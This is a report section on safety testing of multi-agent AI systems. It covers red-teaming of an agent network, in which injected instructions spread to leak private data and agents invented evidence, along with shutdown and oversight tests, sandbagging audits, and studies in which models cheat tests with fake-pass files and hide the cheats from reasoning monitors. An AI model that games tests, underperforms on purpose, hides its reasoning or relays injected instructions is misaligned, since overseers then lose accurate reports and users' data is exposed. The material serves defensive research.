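No design was safest in every setting. The star was the riskiest layout for browsing but the safest team layout for coding. Shared memory also had inconsistent effects, and splitting the work among more specialists raised the risk in some cases and lowered it in others. One possible reason is that agents that see only part of a request are less able to recognise the harm, but the experiments did not isolate this cause.

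A design's performance on harmless requests was a poor guide to its safety. On browsing tasks, the designs completed 81% to 98% of harmless requests and 3% to 38% of harmful ones. The choice of model also mattered a lot. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browsing tasks and none of the harmful coding tasks. The tests show that security depends on design, but because they involved a malicious user, they do not show which design best resists a component with its own goal.

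A strong component can also inherit the weakness of one it relies on. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), an orchestrator running on Claude Opus 5 had to find facts in a set of documents that included a forgery. When it delegated the reading to the weaker Haiku 4.5, the system accepted false information on 20 of 180 facts, close to the 22 that Haiku accepted alone. That error rate was 10.6 percentage points higher than when Opus read the documents itself. Testing Opus alone would have missed almost all of these errors.

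Larger networks can fail in ways that a seven-component test cannot reproduce. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on a live internal platform where over 100 agents, each acting for a person, had built up weeks of history. The researchers identified four risks that arise between agents:

- **Propagation:** one message told an agent to reveal private data and pass the instruction on. It reached all six agents in the test group and circulated for over twelve minutes.
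- **Amplification:** a false accusation drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented supporting evidence.
- **Trust capture:** three accounts run by the attacker vouched for one another, and agents that tried to check the story asked those same accounts.
- **Invisibility:** an agent rewrote the attacker's request in its own words before passing it on, which hid where the request came from.

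Some agents also became more resistant. One wrote a statement about privacy that became a top post, and others later echoed it when refusing attacks that had worked before. This is encouraging, but it also means earlier attacks had changed the system under test. These case studies do not show how often such attacks succeed. A system with one operator and restricted links should be less exposed to them.

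In Yang and colleagues' audit, 42 of 44 evaluations also kept the set of agents fixed, and the other two allowed only limited creation of new agents. An operator whose planner can start new coders should include that ability in the test, and should repeat the most important cases after changing a model, a role or a link.

### Testing shutdown, repair and human oversight

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends that an organisation that governs all its agents test them together in the configuration it plans to use. The organisation should start with a few agents and limited actions, and add complexity only as its confidence in the controls grows.

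They also recommend introducing faults on purpose. In the software system, the operator could corrupt a test report, delay the reviewer's verdicts or make the memory store unavailable, then measure whether the system contains the problem, makes it worse or recovers. These tests can reveal a defence that works only when all the other components are working. For example, the gateway might release changes without a verdict when the reviewer is slow.

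The operator should test shutdown separately. Stopping an orchestrator should stop any agents it started, and a time limit should end any that miss the signal. The operator should also check that it can return a long-running task to a saved state.

The people who supervise the system are also part of the defence. Reid and colleagues suggest adding known bad outputs to the normal stream of approvals and measuring how many the reviewers catch under their usual workload. Suppose a reviewer catches 18 of 20 bad changes with plenty of time, but only 9 of 20 during a normal day. The operator should then count on a 45% detection rate, and might reduce the number of changes each person reviews. Reviewers should also try to reconstruct completed tasks from the logs, because they need to be able to follow ordinary work before they can trace a captured component.

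The report acknowledges that good methods for testing whole systems do not yet exist. The number of possible states grows very quickly with the number of agents, and agents adapt to one another, so even a careful test may differ substantially from live use.

### Planted goals and trained goals

The main weakness of the evidence is that most experiments create the bad component by instructing it to be bad. According to *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers studying misaligned agents typically do this through the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives. The goal is then written in the component's context, so a probe may detect the text of the goal rather than an intention to pursue it. The component may also pursue the goal less flexibly than one that learned it in training. The attacks in *ORBIT* also followed fixed templates, which Hagag and colleagues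 think probably made some defences look better than they are.

How a model acquires a hidden behaviour can affect how easily testers find it. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 models that researchers trained to have hidden behaviours and, in many cases, not to admit them. Models that learned from documents describing the behaviour were easier to expose than models that learned from demonstrations of it. Similarly, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), models that deliberately underperformed were harder to detect when they learned by imitating a weaker model than when their training came from instructions to underperform.

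Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied something closer to the case that matters here. They trained small coding models on documents about a testing environment, then rewarded them for passing tests they could cheat on. The models learned to cheat, although they were given no instructions that mentioned cheating during the reward training. One trick was to add a file that made failed tests appear as passes.

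The researchers then showed the trained models' solutions to other models as examples for new tasks. After seeing ten solutions from one cheating model, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its own submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. On hard tasks, the cheating sometimes continued through a chain of models after the original cheating model was no longer present.

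A monitor that read only the models' reasoning would have missed many of these cases. Two of the four trained models hid or disguised about 30% of their cheats in their written reasoning, and the other two hid or disguised nearly all of theirs, although the training did not reward concealment. Code review let fewer cheats through, but separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

This is good evidence that a trained habit can spread without anyone putting it in a prompt. It is weaker evidence about strategic components, because the models had learned a few tricks and were not planning how to get past the reviewers. None of these experiments ran a trained, strategic component inside a fully defended system for days.

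An operator can narrow this gap by testing several versions of the bad component. The operator can instruct one version to pursue a goal, which takes little effort and is useful for finding obvious flaws. The operator can train another to pursue the goal, with nothing about it in the component's prompt or notes. For the most important roles, a team of testers should also study the defences and improve the component's strategy after each run. If the defences stop the instructed version but not the others, the operator should base any decision about live use on the versions that got through.
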